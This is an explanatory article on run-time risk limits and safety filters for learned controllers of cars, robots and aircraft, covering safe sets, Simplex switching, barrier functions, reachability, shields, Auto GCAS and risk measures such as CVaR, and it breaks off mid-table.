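# Run-time risk limits on learned controllers: when and how they should override or bias a policy

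## What a risk limit on a learned controller is

A learned controller is a program that steers a physical machine by a rule learned from data rather than written by an engineer. Such programs drive cars, fly drones and move robot arms. The rule is called the policy. It usually picks sensible actions but occasionally picks a disastrous one. A run-time risk limit is a separate check that works while the machine is moving. It estimates how dangerous the policy's next action would be and, if the estimate is too high, changes what the machine does. Several research communities have built such checks, often without reading one another's work. In their review of the field, *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) complain of clashing terminology and of old ideas that neighbouring groups reinvent.

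### The control loop

A controller works in a cycle. Sensors deliver an observation: a camera image, a laser scan, the joint angles of an arm. The policy turns the observation into an action, such as a steering angle and a throttle setting. Motors and brakes carry the action out, the world moves to a new state, and the sensors report again. The state is the collection of quantities that suffice to predict what comes next; for a car on a straight road, position and speed will often do. Hsu and colleagues write one turn of the cycle as

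xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, dₖ),

where x is the state, u the action, and d everything that affects the outcome and that the controller cannot choose, such as wind, worn motors, or errors in the formula f.

The cycle repeats many times a second, but the policy does not always use a new observation each time. *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), gives the example of π₀, a policy for robot arms. It computes 50 actions at once and carries out 25 of them, at 50 actions a second, before it computes the next batch. The robot therefore acts on an old observation for half a second, during which a car at 10 m/s would travel 5 m. This is one reason to let a policy propose actions slowly while a separate layer checks them at a faster rate.

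### Why a learned policy fails without warning

Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task, often thousands of times, and training adjusts a neural network until its actions resemble theirs. In reinforcement learning, the designer writes a numerical reward (for example, progress along a track minus a penalty for crashing), and training adjusts the network to raise the total reward over many trials, usually in a simulator. Neither method shows where the policy will work. Demonstrations cover only the situations the demonstrators met, and reinforcement learning raises the average reward across trials, so a policy can score well and still make rare but terrible mistakes.

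Training does not specify how a policy behaves away from its training data. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) describes a racing policy that drives a familiar track flawlessly but may steer into the wall when the lighting changes or the tyres lose grip. The network still outputs steering angles in the same format and at the same rate, with no indication that they are now useless. Errors also compound, because a slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar observation, on which the next action is likely to be worse. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) lists these compounding errors among the main obstacles to deploying learned robots.

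Many policies assign probabilities to their candidate actions, but these may not show how risky an action is, because a policy that has learned to copy actions has not learned whether they will succeed. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) tested this on OpenVLA, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and returns robot movements. A risk score based on the unmodified policy's own probabilities ranked a failed attempt as riskier than a successful one about 45% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result comes from one model on one simulated benchmark, so confidence may still be useful elsewhere. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied the same family of policies and found that their stated confidence did not match their actual success rate, a problem called miscalibration.

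The action itself carries no warning, but other signals may. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines two such signals, a run of observations unlike those in training and a persistently wide spread in the actions that the policy generates. Agia compares successive batches of planned actions and treats sharp disagreement between them as a sign of trouble. In each case, somebody has to build an extra system to detect the signal and decide how the machine should respond.

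### Failure set and safe set

A car travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall too wide to steer around illustrates the central idea. Its brakes can decelerate it at 5 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its braking deceleration, which gives 100/10, or 10 m. If the car is 8 m from the wall, no action open to the controller can prevent a crash, even though the car has not hit anything yet and every dial on the dashboard looks normal.

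The failure set contains the states that the system must never enter; for the car, those in which it has struck the wall. All remaining states make up the constraint set, and the car at 8 m is still among them. The safe set is smaller. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define it as a part of the constraint set with one further property: from every state in it, some available sequence of controls keeps the system inside it for the whole period of interest. For the car this comes to a single inequality. With s for the distance to the wall, the state is safe if

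s ≥ v²/(2a).

The difference between the two sides, s − v²/(2a), is the stopping margin, the room that would be left if the car braked fully from now on. At 8 m and 10 m/s it is −2 m. A car at the same spot doing 8.9 m/s would just stop in time, so safety depends on speed as well as distance. A check that detects only present violations will pass the car at 8 m and 10 m/s and report a violation only when it crashes.

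The definition requires only that some control exists that would avoid failure. The policy may not choose that control, and a risk limit has to cover the cases where it doesn't. A safe set is also not necessarily useful. The set of states in which a car is parked satisfies the definition, since a parked car can stay parked. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype driverless cars that did not merge into moderately busy traffic and took the off-ramp instead. Designers therefore look for the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which failure is still avoidable. The inequality above describes this set exactly for a car with only a wall ahead, but nobody can compute it in full for a walking robot with dozens of joints.

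### Risk, and three reasons for not knowing it

The inequality assumes it is certain whether the car can stop. In most real situations the outcome is uncertain, so the controller needs a notion of risk. Risk here means the probability of harm together with its severity, over a stated period. The EU AI Act's definition of risk, given in the European Commission's *Article 3*, also combines the probability of harm with its severity.

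The period a risk limit covers is easy to leave out, but the limit means little without it. Suppose a controller has a one-in-a-million chance of crashing each second, independently of earlier seconds. That risk looks very small, but it adds up to about 0.36% over an hour, or an average of one crash in every 280 hours of driving, which is unacceptable over a year.

Severity can also vary while the probability of failure stays the same. If the car at 8 m brakes at once, it still hits the wall, but at about 4.5 m/s, with a fifth of the energy it would have at full speed. A limit that counts only entries into the failure set treats this crash the same as one at full speed, though the difference would matter to passengers.

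The probability is uncertain for three reasons, which call for different remedies. Some of the uncertainty is chance in the world. A pedestrian may or may not step out in front of the wall, and even a perfect model of the car would not predict which. Some comes from the designer's incomplete knowledge of the car. The designer assumed a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², but on this road surface it may be 3 m/s². More data or a brake test would reduce this uncertainty. The rest is sensor error. A range finder accurate to within a metre may report 10.5 m when the wall is 9.5 m away, which is enough to determine whether the car can stop in time. Delay has the same effect, since an image a tenth of a second old shows the wall a metre farther away than it is.

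All of this can be combined mathematically into the single term d, as Hsu and colleagues do for brevity. The kind of guarantee a limit can provide then depends on what the designer assumes about d. If d can take any value within a fixed bound, the designer can try to guarantee safety against the worst value. If d follows a known probability distribution, the designer can require that the probability of failure stay below a chosen level, which is called a chance constraint. Past frequencies may support a distribution for pedestrians but rarely support one for the ways the model itself could be wrong, and a careful probability estimate for pedestrians does not account for errors in the model.

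Every such guarantee holds only under certain conditions, called the operational design domain (ODD). The term comes from the driving industry, where it covers conditions such as geography, weather and time of day. For a risk limit, it covers the limit's own assumptions about braking, sensor accuracy and the maximum size of disturbances. If the limit assumes braking at 5 m/s² but rain has reduced the true figure to 3 m/s², the check can wrongly report that a state is safe. At 12 m from the wall, it computes a stopping margin of 2 m, but the car needs 16.7 m to stop.

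Borquez and Fisac distinguish this domain from the policy's competence domain, the conditions in which training has made the policy reliable. The two domains can differ. On a dry track, the policy is unreliable at a type of corner that was missing from its training, even though the check is still sound. On a familiar track in the rain, the check may fail before the policy does.

### Monitor, fallback and intervention rule

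A run-time check of this kind is a safety filter that sits between the policy and the motors. It has three parts. The monitor computes how dangerous a state or proposed action is. The fallback is an action or controller that the designer trusts to keep the system safe, such as braking to a stop. The intervention rule determines when and how the filter changes the policy's action.

Suppose the car is 10.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the controller makes a new decision every tenth of a second, and the policy proposes to hold speed. The car needs 10 m to stop, so its present state is safe, but the monitor checks the state that the proposal leads to. By the next decision the car would be 9.5 m from the wall and would still need 10 m, so the proposal fails. The fallback, full braking, passes because it leaves the car 9.53 m away at 9.5 m/s, from where it needs 9.03 m to stop. If braking can stop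 the car in time now, and the filter admits only actions after which it still can, then braking will work at every later step, provided that the model is right.

An override replaces the policy's action with another one. In the example, the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s², and the policy's command to hold speed no longer has any effect.

A correction changes the action only as much as the limit requires. For the car, braking at about 2.5 m/s² is enough to pass the test, half of what the override would apply. This gentler braking uses up the half metre of margin, so the car must brake fully from the next cycle on. Filters can reduce this problem by limiting how fast the margin shrinks, which is the purpose of the barrier conditions common in control theory.

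A bias leaves every action available but changes how the actions rank. Suppose the car is still 20 m away, and the policy scores holding speed at 1.0, easing off at 0.9 and braking hard at 0.4, while a separate estimate puts the chance of an eventual collision at 0.30, 0.05 and 0.01. (These figures are invented.) Subtracting the risk from each score leaves 0.70, 0.85 and 0.39, so the car eases off. If the policy had scored holding speed at 1.2, that action would have come out at 0.90 and the car would have held its speed despite the risk. A strong enough preference can always outweigh the risk in this way, unless the designer makes the weight on risk very large, in which case the bias behaves much like a prohibition.

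Real designs mix these forms. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) searches for the safe action closest to the policy's proposal and switches to a separate safety policy if it finds none, using override as a backup for correction. Borquez and Fisac describe a filter that blends the policy's command with a braking command once the stopping margin falls below a threshold. A bias acts all the time. Override and correction are usually binary, as *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out, and leave the policy's action unchanged until it fails the test.

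### Four views and what divides them

There are four broad, competing views on how to build a risk limit. The first is that a check separate from the policy, and independent of its task, should replace or correct any action that would take the system out of the safe set. The second is that absolute safety is unattainable in an uncertain world, so the designer should state how much risk is allowable and have the controller stay within that limit. The limit can be a probability of failure or an average over the worst outcomes (the conditional value at risk, or CVaR). The third is that the policy itself should choose cautiously, so that the system rarely comes close to needing an intervention. The fourth is that risk should be managed over the whole operation, using a risk budget for the mission and rules for where the system may run and when a person takes over.

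An engineer can hold more than one of these views at once, and many designs draw on two or three. The disagreements are sharper at the level of particular questions:

- **Which variables should the limit use?** Distance and speed suffice for the car and the wall. They do not for a robot hand holding a wet glass, and a camera image contains far more than anyone can write an inequality about.
- **When should it act?** The car can wait until 10 m and brake with full force, or start slowing at 20 m and perhaps annoy its passengers for nothing. An intervention where the policy's own action would have been safe is a false alarm.
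- **Does overriding harm the policy?** A policy trained without the filter may find itself, after an override, in situations that it has never met.
- **What is the limit worth when its model is wrong?** The car in the rain had a filter that was working exactly as its designer intended.
- **How much risk is acceptable, and who decides?** No equation supplies the number, and the people who choose it are often not the ones standing near the wall.

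## The case for a separate override

The argument for a separate override begins with the difficulty of proving a learned policy safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the commercial aviation standard, which requires stringent evidence of safety for any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Flight testing cannot provide such evidence for a neural network. Similarly, for cars, *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that testing an automated driving system to the usual acceptance rate would take hundreds of millions of miles. Retraining changes the network, so the miles already driven may no longer count as evidence.

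Supporters of a separate override would not require proof that the policy is safe. The policy may propose any action, and a simpler mechanism that engineers can check can override it. Because this mechanism works without knowledge of the task, Hobbs and colleagues expect it to be easier to verify than the policy. Verifying it gets no harder as the policy becomes more complex, and engineers can replace the policy without verifying the mechanism again. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a run-time check should supplement existing confidence in the policy, not replace it. Standards bodies have moved in the same direction. Hess and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, requires supervisory and limiting logic around the learned part, which may include backup functions that use no AI.

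### Switching to a trusted controller

The simplest design is the Simplex architecture. In every cycle, the primary controller (the learned policy or a human pilot) and a trusted backup controller each compute a command from the current state. A monitor checks whether the primary controller is about to take the system across a safety boundary, and decision logic then sends one of the two commands to the motors without blending them.

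The designer must also decide when the policy gets control back. A latched filter keeps the backup in charge until some release condition holds, such as a reset by an operator. An unlatched filter returns control as soon as the check passes. Suppose the car from the previous section has an unlatched filter and begins full braking 10.5 m from the wall at 10 m/s. Its stopping margin stays at half a metre as it slows. Coasting for a tenth of a second uses less margin at lower speeds, and at 5 m/s it uses exactly half a metre, so the check passes. The policy regains control and holds the car's speed, and a tenth of a second later the brakes come on hard again. This switching, called chatter, can wear out actuators, Hobbs and colleagues note, and passengers dislike it.

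Engineers disagree about how much they must prove about the backup in advance. Some rigorously verify the backup, the monitor and the switch so that they can certify an aircraft whose primary controller they cannot certify. Others assume nothing about the backup. Their system simulates it in each cycle and keeps the most recent plan that passed, so it can revert to that plan at any time. Hobbs and colleagues say that both approaches can yield formal guarantees.

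*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a Simplex design on a taxiing aircraft. A Collins Aerospace neural network estimated the position of the runway's centre line from camera images, and the aircraft steered by that estimate. Separate monitors estimated the same position from satellite navigation, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and the system relied on whichever was most certain at the time. It could leave the speed unchanged, slow the aircraft or halt it. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, so the aircraft stopped on the runway less often than it would have with a halt command alone.

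To provoke failures, the engineers trained a network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer's slides give no success rates, and the network was deliberately poor. Still, the demonstration shows why a monitor should use different sensors from the policy where possible, because afternoon shadows do not affect a satellite receiver.

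### The condition that covers every policy

Simplex is only a layout, and a badly chosen monitor or backup would make it useless. Hsu and colleagues supply the missing condition. Write π(x) for the fallback's action in state x, and Δ(x, u) for the number that the monitor computes for a proposed action u. The monitor may return zero or more only if the system has not already failed and if, after action u, the fallback could keep it from failing for all time. This must hold for every disturbance within the assumed bounds. The filter's output, φ(x, u), must then satisfy

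Δ(x, π(x)) ≥ 0 ⟹ Δ(x, φ(x, u)) ≥ 0, for every u.

Whenever the fallback's action would pass the check, the action sent to the motors must pass it too, whatever the policy proposed. Hsu and colleagues prove that, under this rule, a machine that starts in a state where the fallback passes will never enter the failure set under any policy.

The proof extends the earlier reasoning about the braking car to any fallback. The fallback passes now, so the filter's output passes. The fallback can therefore still keep the machine safe in the next state, so it passes there as well. This holds regardless of the policy's training or quality, even if the policy produces random numbers or an opponent designed it to cause a crash. The fallback may never run, since the filter only preserves the option of running it later.

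The definition permits an over-cautious monitor that rejects some safe actions. Such a monitor might bring the machine to a state from which the fallback works and then reject the fallback's action there, in which case the condition above does not constrain the filter. Switching filters avoid this problem because they apply the fallback whenever the monitor rejects the policy's action, and the previous cycle's check has already established that the fallback is safe.

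According to the theorem, engineers need a good fallback and a monitor that can verify it, but the theorem does not provide a way to get either. The main technical methods are different ways of getting them. Hsu and colleagues also show that an ideal filter need not reduce the policy's performance below what is safely achievable.

### Computing the safe set in advance

Reachability methods compute the largest possible safe set before the machine runs. They treat safety as a pursuit game between the controller, which tries to avoid failure, and the disturbance, which tries to cause it. The designer first chooses a margin function g(x) that is negative inside the failure set. For the car, this can be the distance to the wall. A computer then lays a grid over all states and applies the following update at each point until the numbers stop changing:

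V(x) ← min { g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d)) }.

The calculation starts with V equal to g, and each pass extends the calculation one time step further ahead. For the car at 8 m and 10 m/s, V starts at 8 and falls until it settles at −2 after 20 passes, which cover the two seconds the car needs to stop. The final value is the smallest distance the car will ever have to the wall under the best control and the worst disturbance. With no disturbance, this is the stopping margin from the previous section. If wear can reduce the braking from 5 m/s² to as little as 4 m/s², the worst case is 4 m/s², and the edge of the safe set at 10 m/s moves from 10 m to 12.5 m.

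A filter based on V lets a proposed action through if V would stay at zero or above afterwards under the worst disturbance. Otherwise, it applies the action that maximises the worst-case V. It therefore intervenes only at the last possible moment, and no filter with the same guarantee could interfere less. Hess and colleagues simulated a car that starts 8 m from a wall at 6 m/s with a policy that never brakes. The filter does nothing until the car is 3.6 m from the wall, the edge of the safe set at that speed, and then brakes at the full 5 m/s².

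The amount of computation depends on the size of the grid, which grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 points for each variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points, and six variables need a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit for general systems at about six continuous state variables.

### Barrier functions

A control barrier function lets a filter act earlier and more gently. The designer writes down a function h(x) that is zero or more inside a safe set, and the filter limits how fast h may shrink. In discrete time the rule is

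h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.2, each cycle may use up at most a fifth of the margin that remains. The margin can therefore approach zero but never cross it.

The stopping car can serve as an example once more, with h = distance − v²/(2a), braking of up to 5 m/s² and a cycle of 0.1 s. At 15 m and 10 m/s, h is 15 − 10 = 5, so the next value must be at least 4. If the car coasts, it will be 14 m away and still doing 10 m/s, which gives h = 4. Coasting is just allowed. At 13 m, h is 3 and the next value must be at least 2.4, but coasting would leave only 2. The car has to brake. If it brakes at b m/s², it ends the cycle 12 + 0.005b metres from the wall at a speed of 10 − 0.1b, and the condition becomes

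2 + 0.205b − 0.001b² ≥ 2.4,

which requires b to be about 2 m/s².

A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier, as the same calculation shows for a car at 10 m/s:

| γ | Coasting allowed down to | Braking required at 13 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 m | none |
| 0.5 | 12 m | none |
| 0.2 | 15 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 0.1 | 20 m | 3.5 m/s² |

At γ = 1 the rule only requires that h stay at zero or above, which is the plain check from the previous section.

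When the policy's action breaks the rule, the filter replaces it with the nearest permitted one. If the control input enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does for many machines, finding that action is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation that a computer can solve many times a second. Hess and colleagues ran such a filter on their car, with a continuous-time rule that corresponds to γ = 0.2 at this cycle length. By their formula, the car at 6 m/s starts to brake at 6.6 m instead of 3.6 m, and its deceleration builds up gradually.

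The rule works only if h is chosen so that, from every state in the safe set, some available action satisfies the rule. The stopping margin meets this requirement because full braking keeps it constant. Distance to the wall does not, because at 1 m and 10 m/s a car under full braking still moves 0.975 m closer in the next tenth of a second, while γ = 0.2 allows only 0.2 m. The quadratic program would have no solution, and the car would crash even with the filter on. There is no general method for finding a valid h. An optimisation technique called sum-of-squares programming can search for one automatically, but it typically needs polynomial equations of motion. Where V from the reachability calculation is smooth enough, it is itself a valid barrier function, but the designer then has to compute it on a grid.

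### Checking that a backup plan still exists

A predictive filter checks safety only from the machine's current state, so it doesn't need a description of the whole safe set. In the simplest version, model predictive shielding, the filter simulates the policy's proposed action for one cycle and then simulates the fallback. If the simulated path avoids the failure set and ends in a small set of states that the designer knows to be safe, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, the fallback takes over. A simulation in an earlier cycle has already shown that the fallback works from the current state.

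The small set of states where the path ends is usually easy to find. A car or a helicopter can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop, can circle in clear air, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that stays clear of its neighbour.

More elaborate predictive filters search in every cycle for a complete plan rather than relying on a fixed fallback. The plan must end in a known safe state, and its first action must be as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. If the search fails, the system can continue with the last plan that worked. Hess and colleagues tested this on their car with a look-ahead of 30 steps of 0.05 s and a very small set of end states, those in which the car has stopped short of the wall. The predictive filter behaved almost exactly like the reachability filter, even though it was not given the safe set.

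The length of the look-ahead limits what such a filter can accept. With a look-ahead of 1.5 s, a car braking at 5 m/s² can stop in time only from 7.5 m/s or less. A car at 10 m/s needs 2 s to stop, so the filter would find no valid plan for it even if the wall were a kilometre away. The designer can lengthen the look-ahead, but prediction errors grow with the length of the simulated path. The designer can also find a larger set of safe end states, but that takes more offline work.

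To account for errors in the model, the filter can compute all the states that the machine might reach under the fallback, given the assumed disturbances, rather than a single path. It then checks that none of those states is a failure. Engineers often call this set of states a tube. When the tube is wide, the filter refuses more of the policy's actions.

The same reasoning can cover things the machine has not yet seen. Hsu and colleagues describe a robot that explores an unmapped building and adds floor to its map once its sensors confirm it is clear. Its filter rejects any action after which the robot could no longer brake to a stop inside the mapped area. If the building is static and the map contains no errors, the robot never hits anything, whatever its exploration policy proposes. The guarantee would no longer hold if a person walked into the mapped area.

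### Shields over finite models

When a problem has a finite number of states, or a designer can make them finite by rounding, a computer can find the safe set by elimination. In reinforcement learning, "shield" often means any run-time filter active during training, as Hobbs and colleagues note, but it also has the narrower meaning of a table of permitted actions computed from a finite model.

Suppose a toy car moves along a row of squares towards a wall. Its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 squares per step. In each step it may keep its speed or change it by one, and then it moves the number of squares given by its new speed. It crashes if it runs out of squares.

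The computer first removes every state in which all actions cause an immediate crash. At speed 2 with no free squares ahead, the car still moves one square when it brakes, so the computer removes that state. It also removes speed 3 with zero or one free square. On the second pass, the computer treats the removed states as crashes. This eliminates speed 3 with two free squares, because braking avoids an immediate crash but leads to speed 2 with no free squares. A third pass removes nothing, so the remaining states form the largest safe set.

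The shield then permits only actions that lead to surviving states. With five free squares and a speed of 2, the car may brake or keep its speed. It may not accelerate, because that would leave it with two squares at speed 3. The shield can give the policy the list of permitted actions before it chooses, or replace a forbidden choice afterwards.

This is the reachability calculation in another form. The proof is exact, but only for the finite model, so the designer has to make sure that every movement of the real machine corresponds to a move in the model. The number of states also multiplies with each added variable, as the number of grid points does.

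### When nobody can compute the safe set

One objection is that these methods work for simple cases such as a car facing a wall, but fail for the machines that need them most, which have too many state variables. A single rigid body moving freely in space already has twelve (position, velocity, orientation and rotation rates), and a walking robot has many more. Supporters of overrides concede much of this. Hess and colleagues go further and say that proving a safe set valid can take as much effort as validating the control function it guards. Cofer's slides list a similar potential problem, that engineers may not be able to build a monitor and a backup that are simpler to verify than the network. If they can't, the argument for a separate override loses its main premise.

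One response is to settle for a smaller safe set. Any set with the right property gives a sound filter, and the only drawback of a small one is that the filter intervenes when it doesn't need to. Other responses are to split the system into parts with few variables each, or to check a single backup path at run time instead of computing a set.

Researchers have also tried to learn the monitor and the fallback from data. Recovery RL, published in 2021 by Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, was an influential early version. It trains one policy for the task and another for recovery. A separate network, the safety critic, estimates how likely an action is to lead to a later failure. It learns first from recorded examples of failures. When the estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. This is a Simplex switch with trained components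 instead of engineered ones, and it requires no equations of motion.

A filter built on a learned critic also comes with no guarantee, Hsu and colleagues point out, because nothing ensures that the network's estimate is right. Critics that learn only from whether the machine failed learn slowly, because failures are rare, and they need examples of failure to learn anything. That rules out learning on a real robot unless the designers have a good simulator or old failure data.

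Later work addressed both problems. Some researchers replaced the yes-or-no failure signal with the margin g, so that the network also learns from near misses. Others trained the safety policy against a second network that controls the disturbance and searches for the pushes most likely to cause a failure. A four-legged robot trained this way learned to stay on its feet when a person kicked it, a task well beyond what a grid could handle.

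The most promising step in the review by Hsu and colleagues is to use a learned fallback without trusting it. Training produces a skilful recovery policy, and a predictive filter simulates it in every cycle before relying on it. If the policy is bad, the simulated recovery fails and the filter refuses more actions, but it does not approve an unsafe one as long as the model and its error bounds are right. This restores the guarantee. It also answers part of Cofer's worry, because engineers have to verify the simulation and the set of safe end states, but not the network. They still need a trustworthy simulation and some state in which the machine can safely remain. Both are harder to obtain for a robot in mid-stride than for a car with brakes.

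### Auto GCAS on the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service with the US Air Force in 2014, is a Simplex design with a single backup manoeuvre. Its engineers did not try to compute a safe set, and the aircraft has far too many state variables to compute one on a grid. Auto GCAS guards a human pilot, not a learned policy.

The system uses satellite navigation and a digital map of the terrain. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares this path with the ground plus a safety buffer. As long as the path stays above the buffer, the system does nothing, even if the aircraft is diving. When the path touches the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It hands control back once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

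In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. His aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, the designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their last was to prevent collisions. To avoid doing harm, the system must not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed, when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or during aerial refuelling. Hobbs and colleagues justify such rules by noting that, with a faulty navigation unit, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To avoid interfering, the system does not act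 during landings, and the pilot can switch it off.

The ranking reflects how pilots would react to mistakes. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, a recovery with no collision ahead, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, leaving them unprotected. To find out how late the system should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used these runs to set a limit of 1.5 s. If the system starts its recovery less than 1.5 s before the last moment at which the manoeuvre would still clear the ground, they do not count the intervention as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

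Shapiro reports that tests ending in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. The highest published count of saves is 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, from *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, an undated page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The difference may only mean that one page is older.

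These counts are good evidence that a separate override can save lives in service, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system failed to prevent and the hours flown. The laboratory, which claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes, is one of the system's developers.

Auto GCAS also departs from the filter theorem because the pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, so the theorem's guarantee for every policy does not apply. Giving a trained pilot that control is reasonable, since the pilot rarely flies at the ground and may know something that the map does not show. A learned policy should not have the same control, because it might push against the limit on every flight.

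### Learned agents on the X-62A

The nearest test of the same idea with learned policies used the X-62A, a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force Test Pilot School tries out flight software. AFRL reports that AI agents piloted it through advanced fighter manoeuvres in 12 flight tests in December 2022. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team then progressed, over 21 test flights, to mock dogfights between machine-learning agents and a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

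In Kohler's account, the separate safeguard was the safety pilots aboard the aircraft, who could disengage the AI at any moment. This is a Simplex arrangement with a person as both monitor and backup. The pilots never had to intervene during the dogfights, which is encouraging about the agents but is little evidence of how well an override would have worked.

The programme continued in 2026, when an agent flew 27 intercepts against a live target in eight flights, using data from an onboard infrared sensor, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* reports that a safety pilot was on board for these flights too. A parallel series of tests in April came closer to an automatic filter. It included "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within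 limits that their users set, according to a Test Pilot School release on EIN Presswire, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. None of these accounts describes an automatic layer overriding a learned agent in flight. For learned policies in fighter aircraft, the public record supports a separate override operated by a pilot, but does not show that an automatic one works.

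## The case for a stated amount of risk

A worst-case filter can guarantee that a car will never hit the wall only if its designer can put a limit on how weak the brakes will get. Suppose the brakes normally deliver 5 m/s², but the designer cannot rule out ice, on which they deliver almost nothing. The filter then cannot rely on any stopping distance and has to keep the car parked. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, remark that a car whose goal is never to crash "would never leave the garage". Shields computed from finite models have the same problem. A classical shield blocks every action that has any positive probability of leading to a bad state, and according to *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) this may rule out most actions.

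In practice the designer picks a bound, such as braking of at least 4 m/s², and treats weaker braking as impossible when it is only unlikely. The designer has therefore accepted some risk without saying how much. Supporters of a stated allowance want that amount made explicit so that the controller can pick the best action within it.

### Measuring the risk of a late stop

Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s and starts to brake 15 m from the wall. With 95% probability the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s², and it stops in 10 m. With 5% probability they slow it at only 2.5 m/s². The car would then need 20 m to stop, so it would hit the wall at √(10² − 2 × 2.5 × 15) = 5 m/s.

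A chance constraint limits only the probability of failure. Here that probability is 5%, so the car satisfies a limit of 10% but violates a limit of 1%. To satisfy the 1% limit, it would have to start braking at 20 m.

The other measures also take account of how bad the outcome is. Let the loss Z be the impact speed, which is 5 m/s with weak brakes and 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0.25 m/s. The value at risk (VaR) is the smallest loss that the outcome exceeds with probability no greater than α:

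VaR_α(Z) = min { z : P(Z > z) ≤ α }.

With α = 10%, which many authors call the 90% level, the VaR is 0 because only 5% of outcomes involve an impact. The chance constraint P(Z > 0) ≤ α is equivalent to the VaR limit VaR_α(Z) ≤ 0. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst fraction α of outcomes. Half of the car's worst 10% of outcomes are impacts at 5 m/s and half are safe stops, so the CVaR is 2.5 m/s.

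| Car starts braking at | Chance of impact | Impact speed with weak brakes | Mean | VaR, 90% level | CVaR, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m | 5% | 5 m/s | 0.25 m/s | 0 | 2.5 m/s |
| 10 m | 5% | 7.1 m/s | 0.35 m/s | 0 | 3.5 m/s |

Braking at 10 m instead of 15 m doubles the energy of the possible impact, yet the chance constraint and the VaR are the same for both. The VaR also jumps from 0 to 5 m/s once the level passes 95%. The CVaR changes gradually, so a designer can use it to set a braking point. For example, a CVaR limit of 2 m/s makes the car start braking at 16.8 m.

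All of these measures need probabilities, which a moving robot has to estimate quickly. Allen, Xiao and Rus (2023), in *Learned Risk Metric Maps for Kinodynamic Systems*, do most of the computation in advance. They simulate 32 random two-second continuations from each of many states, then 32 more from the end of each continuation, and calculate how often the robot crashes. They then train a small neural network to predict this risk from local sensor readings. In simulation, they used the network in a guardian that could take control from a reckless driver. It estimated risk 20 to 100 times faster than barrier-function and reachability methods, and the car had 5–15% fewer collisions than with those methods, even though they had complete information about the obstacles. The network offers no guarantee, and it estimates the risk of random driving, which may differ from the risk under the policy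 in charge.

### Axioms for a risk measure

Majumdar and Pavone ask what properties a sensible risk measure should have. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and demands a deposit to cover the costs a robot may cause. A risk measure ρ turns the uncertain cost Z into the size of the deposit. They propose six axioms for ρ, adapted from finance.

| Axiom | Requirement | Meaning for the deposit |
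|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | a robot that never costs more never needs a larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | a certain extra cost adds exactly that amount |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for β ≥ 0 | doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | two robots together never need more than two separate deposits |
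| Comonotone additivity | ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) if Z and Z′ rise and fall together | robots that always fail together get no discount |
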